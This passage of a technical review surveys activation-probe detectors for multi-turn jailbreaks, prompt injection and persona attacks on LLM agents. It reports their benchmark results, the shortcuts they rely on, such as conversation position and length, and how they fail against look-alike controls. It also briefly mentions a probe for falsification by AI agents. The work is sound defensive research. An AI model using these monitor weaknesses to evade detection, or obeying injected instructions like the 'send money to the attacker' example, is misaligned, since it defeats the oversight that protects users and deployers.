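Both methods so far measure where a model's activations are, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measure how they move as the conversation grows. Their detector, DART, is meant for agents that use tools. After each new user message or tool result, it reads the activations of the last token and subtracts the previous reading to get the transition.

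The researchers find their direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average transition in harmless runs from the average in harmful ones. Each new transition gets a score, which is its projection onto this direction, and DART raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold:

total after turn t = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ = ⟨hₜ₊₁ − h₀, u⟩

Here r is the score of one transition, u is the direction, and h₀ and hₜ₊₁ are the first and latest readings. The intermediate readings cancel out, so the total depends only on how far the model has moved since the start. Ten small steps toward unsafe behavior count as much as one large step of the same total size. The individual scores still help identify the message that contributed most.

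#### Removing ordinary movement

Harmless turns also change the activations, and in the ASEval test they usually lowered the detector's running total, which could hide a later attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmless transitions scored −12.7 on average. If harmless turns raised the total instead, a long harmless conversation could set off a false alarm, as it can when a detector adds up message scores.

Wang and colleagues correct the direction in two steps, which they call denoising. First they remove its component along the average harmless transition. For example, suppose the direction in two dimensions is (0.6, 0.8) and harmless turns move the activations by (1, 0) on average. The average harmless turn then adds 0.6 to the total. Removing the first coordinate and rescaling to length 1 gives the direction (0, 1), and the average harmless turn now adds nothing.

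Individual harmless turns still vary around that average, so the second step removes the main directions of this variation. These directions reflected ordinary features of a run, such as whether the new text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was. On Qwen3-8B, the first step alone raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. Also removing one direction of variation raised it to 0.91.

#### Results on two kinds of attack

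In their main tests, Wang and colleagues evaluated DART on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs for each model and benchmark. The MT-AgentRisk benchmark splits a harmful task into user messages that are each acceptable alone, and the ASEval benchmark plants harmful instructions in otherwise harmless runs. Neither benchmark uses persona attacks. The ranges below cover the six models.

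| | ASEval | MT-AgentRisk |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before denoising | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| AUROC after denoising | 0.90 to 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Recall after denoising | 60% to 85% | 100% |
| False-positive rate after denoising | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Denoising accounted for most of the improvement on ASEval, where only about a quarter of the messages and tool results carried an attack. On MT-AgentRisk, where every message advanced the attack, even the uncorrected direction was nearly perfect. The false-positive rates are less certain than they look, because with 40 harmless runs, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

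Wang and colleagues also tried the detector on several benchmarks for indirect prompt injection, with only ten harmful and ten harmless runs per test. The AUROC averaged between 0.73 and 0.93 over the six models, depending on the benchmark. Individual results ranged from 0.14 to 1.00. The lowest was for Qwen3-14B, on a benchmark where the AUROC was at least 0.78 for each of the other five models. At this sample size, a single AUROC of 0.87 has a margin of error of roughly 0.16. The results suggest that the signal is present on more than one benchmark, but there were too few runs to establish how well the detector works on any of them.

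ActorBreaker is the closest test to an ordinary chat, although its attacks involve no change of persona. An attacker hides a harmful goal behind about five innocent questions in a conversation without tools. Without denoising, DART flagged 92% to 100% of successful attacks on five models but only 14% on the sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Two further results bear on whether the method would transfer to personas. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, a direction fitted to injected instructions flagged harmless commands planted in the same way 98% of the time. It had mostly learned to detect that an instruction was present. Such a direction might flag a child's request for pirate talk as readily as an attack. On another benchmark, where the agent chose the unsafe act itself without a planted instruction, the AUROC was at most 0.65 to 0.71 for the stronger models. If a tutor becomes contemptuous without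 being instructed to, its activations might give a similarly weak signal.

### What each method detects and costs

| | "Persona Vectors" | "The Assistant Axis" | "Representation Transitions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Strength of one chosen trait | Distance from the default persona | Movement toward unsafe behavior since the start |
| Data needed to find the direction | Replies under opposed personas | Replies in hundreds of roles | Harmful and harmless runs |
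| Access needed | Reading activations | Reading them, and changing them for capping | Reading activations |
| Likely blind spot | Traits nobody listed | Whether a new persona is harmful | Risks unlike its training attacks |

For the mathematics tutor, a trait direction is probably the best fit. The school knows which traits it wants to protect, and a direction for contempt might avoid flagging the pirate. The axis could detect a wider range of personas, including ones nobody thought of, but with more false alarms. "Representation Transitions" accumulates small changes, and its formula doesn't require the direction to represent harm. A researcher could use a contempt direction instead, but would need to remove ordinary drift there too.

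All three methods need access to activations. A company that rents a closed model through an API normally lacks that access, so only the model's provider could run the detector. With an open model, a deployer can run it themselves but has to find the directions separately for each model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions kept changing early in training before settling, so a provider would be wise to recheck them after substantial retraining.

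Once the direction is known, running the detector takes little computation, because the model has to calculate its activations anyway. DART's projection takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues ran the model a second time over the conversation to get the activations, which took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, but a detector integrated with the model could avoid this second run. Finding the direction takes more work. The Assistant Axis required 330,000 replies per model, whereas DART's directions for the two main benchmarks came from 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs each.

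### Activation probes in deployed systems

In January 2026, two AI developers published results for activation probes meant for real traffic. Both systems are built to detect dangerous requests or answers rather than persona changes, but the results show how such probes perform on long and multi-turn input.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that Google DeepMind trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The table compares the design the researchers selected with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same input.

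| Share of errors | Selected activation probe | Simple linear activation probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn look-alikes flagged | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

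The simple design averages its score over every token, which dilutes a short harmful request just as averaging message scores does. The selected design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which solved most of the problem for very long inputs. But it still missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones, even though the training data included multi-turn attacks.

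Language models generated the multi-turn conversations, and there were few of them. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 259 attacks and 61 harmless look-alikes, which discuss security without becoming malicious. The detector flagged 11.5% of the look-alikes, a far higher rate than for ordinary requests. With so few look-alikes, that figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. In a test for persona injection, harmless role-play would serve the same purpose as these look-alikes.

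Kramár and colleagues use a cascade in which the activation probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Referring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. A cascade also suits persona detection, since the language model could read the conversation and judge whether the user had asked for a game.

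Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also uses a cascade, but it screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear activation probe checks every exchange, and any exchange it flags goes to a second stage that combines an activation probe with a separate classifier. The system evaluates replies in the context of the conversation, which helps when an attacker has arranged for the model to answer in code.

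In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier version. It used about one fortieth of the computation of a language-model classifier that checked every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results don't separate multi-turn attacks from others. The trial was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored traffic without acting on it, but *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that both companies have deployed cascades of this kind.

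Outside these companies, *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested activation probes on harmful requests split over several turns. On six open models, accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. *NeuroFilter* suggests training a separate probe for each kind of misbehavior, because one direction in the activations may not capture several unrelated kinds. A provider that already reads activations for signs of weapons or cyberattacks could add a probe for contempt with almost no extra computation at run time. It would still need examples of multi-turn persona attacks and sincere role-play to set the probe's threshold.

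## Whether activation probes detect the attack or only the conversation around it

An activation probe learns whatever separates attacks from harmless cases in its training data. If the attacks tend to come later in a conversation, or after longer text, the probe can score well by tracking position or length. Length had already inflated the first PsychoPass result, which came from embeddings. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests whether activation probes have the same weakness. The October study covers indirect prompt injection, not personas, but its controls could be adapted to persona detectors.

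### A high score without reading the model

The study used AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel-booking applications. In each run, an AI agent carries out a user's task, such as paying a bill, and reads files or messages through its tools. In an attacked run, some of that text contains a planted instruction, such as "send money to the attacker". Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

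They trained their standard activation probes using a method from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A probe of this kind reads the activations just before each of the agent's replies. That point is labelled "attack" if the agent has just read injected text, and all other such points in the same attacked runs are labelled harmless. Dong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 for eight models on applications, attacks and system prompts that were not in the training data.

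But the harmless moments come from other points in the run, and the injection makes the tool result longer. To test how well these differences alone distinguish attacks from harmless moments, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the number of messages so far. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result and all tool results together. None of the seven depends on the model's activations or the meaning of the text.

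The test had two settings, familiar applications and new applications. In the first, the training and test data came from the same four applications but mostly from different tasks. In the second, the detector was trained on two applications and tested on the other two. The seven numbers gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard activation probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. A high AUROC on this test is therefore not evidence that a detector recognizes injections.

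Dong and colleagues checked for shortcuts by comparing scores on training data with scores on unfamiliar data, and found that the gap narrowed as they added training examples. A narrow gap can rule out shortcuts that exist only in the training data, but not those that exist in both sets. The timing of injections could be a shared shortcut, because AgentDojo plants them at predictable moments throughout. Other shortcuts fail on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that activation probes for malicious requests had accuracies above 98% on familiar datasets and lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

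### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath's next test kept the moment in the conversation the same and changed only the text that the agent had just read. In one example, the agent opens a bill containing a block of text signed with the user's name, which tells it to send money to the attacker. They compared this attack with four variations:

- **Plain-text attack:** the bill contains the attacker's request without the surrounding block. A detector should flag it.
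- **Clean twin:** the bill contains no injection.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the bill contains the same signed block, but with a notice that a meeting has moved.
- **Harmless instruction:** the bill contains a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

The AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The standard activation probes did better, with a median of 0.87 over the six models in familiar applications, so their scores partly reflected the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they still flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. Both results are possible because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If an attack scores 0.95 and its twin 0.8, the order is correct, but the probe flags both.

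The probes also flagged 98% of the look-alikes. The direction that Wang and colleagues fitted to injected instructions, discussed in the previous section, had the same problem with harmless commands.

### Training on matched harmless examples

To address this, Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data. For each attack that used the signed block, they included its clean twin and a look-alike as harmless examples, and the plain-text version as an attack. They also included every moment from runs without an injection. As a result, neither position nor formatting alone predicts the label. They left the harmless instructions out of the training data.

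The table compares the standard activation probes with those trained on matched examples. Each figure is the median share flagged at the default threshold.

| What the agent read | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
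| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The matched version also used a slightly different classifier. That classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data, so most of the improvement came from the added examples.

The examples had to match the attacks closely. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other positions reduced them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes fixed most of the formatting problem but left 37% of twins flagged. Both false-alarm rates fell below 20% only when twins and look-alikes were added together.

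The matched version still relied partly on formatting. It had seen two other attack formats only in attacks, and when the researchers put harmless notices into those formats, it flagged 49% of the notices in familiar applications.

#### Attacks stopped within a false-alarm budget

In deployment, an activation probe like this would usually run first, followed by a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath therefore set a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, then counted how many successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) each detector flagged.

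In familiar applications, the median detection rate was 95% for the matched version and 79% for the standard one. Most of this gain came from changing the classifier, since the new classifier reached 91% without the matched examples. The difference between the two versions was statistically clear for only three of the six models. The 1% false-positive budget also did not hold exactly on the test data, where the matched version flagged between 0% and 11% of normal tool results, depending on the model.

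At this threshold, the main benefit of the matched examples was again fewer false alarms. The matched version flagged 2% of look-alikes, and the standard version flagged 22%. At the default threshold, the matched version made a much larger reduction in the number of results sent to the second check. If 1% of tool results carried an attack, the standard version would send about 315,000 of every million results, and the matched version about 74,000.

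In new applications, the matched version stopped 82% of successful attacks and the standard version stopped 80%. When the researchers instead set the threshold using the new application's own normal traffic, the standard version stopped 87% and the matched version 74%. They explain that such a strict threshold is higher than the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut causes few false alarms.

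The results in new applications also varied widely between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the matched version caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 30% for the standard version. On Qwen3.5-9B, it caught only 31%, compared with 23%. Matched training reliably reduced false alarms in new applications but didn't reliably improve detection.

#### Do the activations add anything?

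Kale and Vishwanath also trained a text classifier that counts the words and word pairs in the latest tool result. With the matched data, it stopped 100% of successful attacks in familiar applications and flagged only 4% of look-alikes, so reading activations had little advantage there. But its threshold transferred badly to new applications, where the classifier stopped 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the matched activation probe. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier again did better, stopping 87% compared with 74% for the probe.

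Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made a similar comparison for harmful requests on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. On every model, a word-count classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts better than Latent Guard, an existing activation-based detector. Activation readings taken just before the reply were more useful, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-positive rate. But this gain came largely from detecting the model's plan to refuse. A persona detector that relied on the same signal would probably miss a tutor that had accepted a contemptuous persona, because it would have no plan to refuse.

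### How far the result extends

The study used one benchmark of tool-using agents, AgentDojo, and one system prompt. Every injection was planted in tool data, and none was designed to evade the detector. The labels record whether the agent read an injection, not whether it obeyed it. AgentDojo also reuses the attacker's account details within each application, so a detector may have learned to recognize an account number in the applications it was trained on.

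Evidence from two other settings makes it less likely that the problem is limited to this benchmark. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. An activation probe separated pages with a malicious banner from ordinary pages with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC was only 0.489 when each malicious banner was compared with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and font. It was 0.718 against harmless instructions in the same banner, so the probe may have picked up some of the meaning. Each comparison used only 20 pairs.

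The other setting is multi-turn chat. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that doesn't read activations. It separated human-written jailbreaks from short artificial chats with an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC fell to 0.76 against real chats with a similar spread of turn counts. The real chats were also messier and covered more sensitive subjects, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

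### Equivalent controls for persona injection

Kale and Vishwanath did not test personas, so the following controls are an inference from their method. They resemble the comparisons proposed earlier for red-team probes, but they test the detector instead of the attack. Suppose an attacker spends several turns getting a mathematics tutor to adopt the persona of a bored older cousin, then asks for complete homework solutions. Three kinds of conversation would show what a detector responds to.

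- **The same number and length of turns.** An ordinary lesson has as many turns as the attack, with messages of about the same length, and the detector scores both at the same turn. If it flags the lesson, it is probably tracking length or position. *SafeDream* provides a partial precedent, since its designers generated a harmless conversation on the same topic, with a similar number of turns, for each attack.
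- **An openly agreed fictional character.** The school allows the tutor to play a pirate, and a child talks to the pirate for as many turns as the attack lasts. If the detector flags this conversation, it may be detecting fiction in general. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that activation probes for deception often flag harmless fiction and role-play. The harmless test prompts in *GuardrailAgent* include role-play, but only in single messages.
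- **The same final request without the persona.** After equally many turns of ordinary lessons, the student asks for the same homework solutions. A filter for forbidden requests should flag this conversation, but a detector of persona changes should not, because the tutor's persona is unchanged.

Pairs of attacked and clean prompts that differ only in the attack are harder to make for a chat than for AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath checked pairs from four of their models, and 85% to 89% were identical apart from the injection. In a persona attack, each message affects the tutor's next reply, so the two conversations diverge almost immediately. One solution would be to keep the whole conversation and change only the system prompt, so that one version permits the character and the other forbids it. The detector could then succeed only by using information about what the deployer allows. Distance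 from the default persona, which the Assistant Axis measures, would probably not be enough to tell the two versions apart.

The same kinds of conversation could also be used to train detectors, with different characters reserved for testing. A detector that had learned not to flag pirate personas might still flag a friendly vampire. The matched activation probes similarly flagged many harmless notices in formats for which their training data had no harmless examples.

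The next table shows how a detector could look excellent without these controls. In this invented example, four persona attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each row compares these attacks with four conversations without persona injection.

| Compared with | Scores | AUROC | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary chats | 0.65, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 |
| Lessons of the same length | 0.95, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.56 | 4 of 4 |
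| An openly agreed character | 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 |
| The same request without the persona | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.44 | 4 of 4 |

The attack scores higher than the short chat in 15 of 16 pairs, but higher than each of the three controls in only seven to nine, about what chance would produce. At a higher threshold of 0.67, the probe would flag no short chats, but it would miss one attack and still flag two or three conversations in each control group.

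A test report should give the false-positive rate for each control separately. The overall rate that Hu and colleagues reported, for example, doesn't show how often their detector flagged the harmless conversations written to resemble attacks. The report should also state recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because a probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an activation probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that allowed them on 1%.
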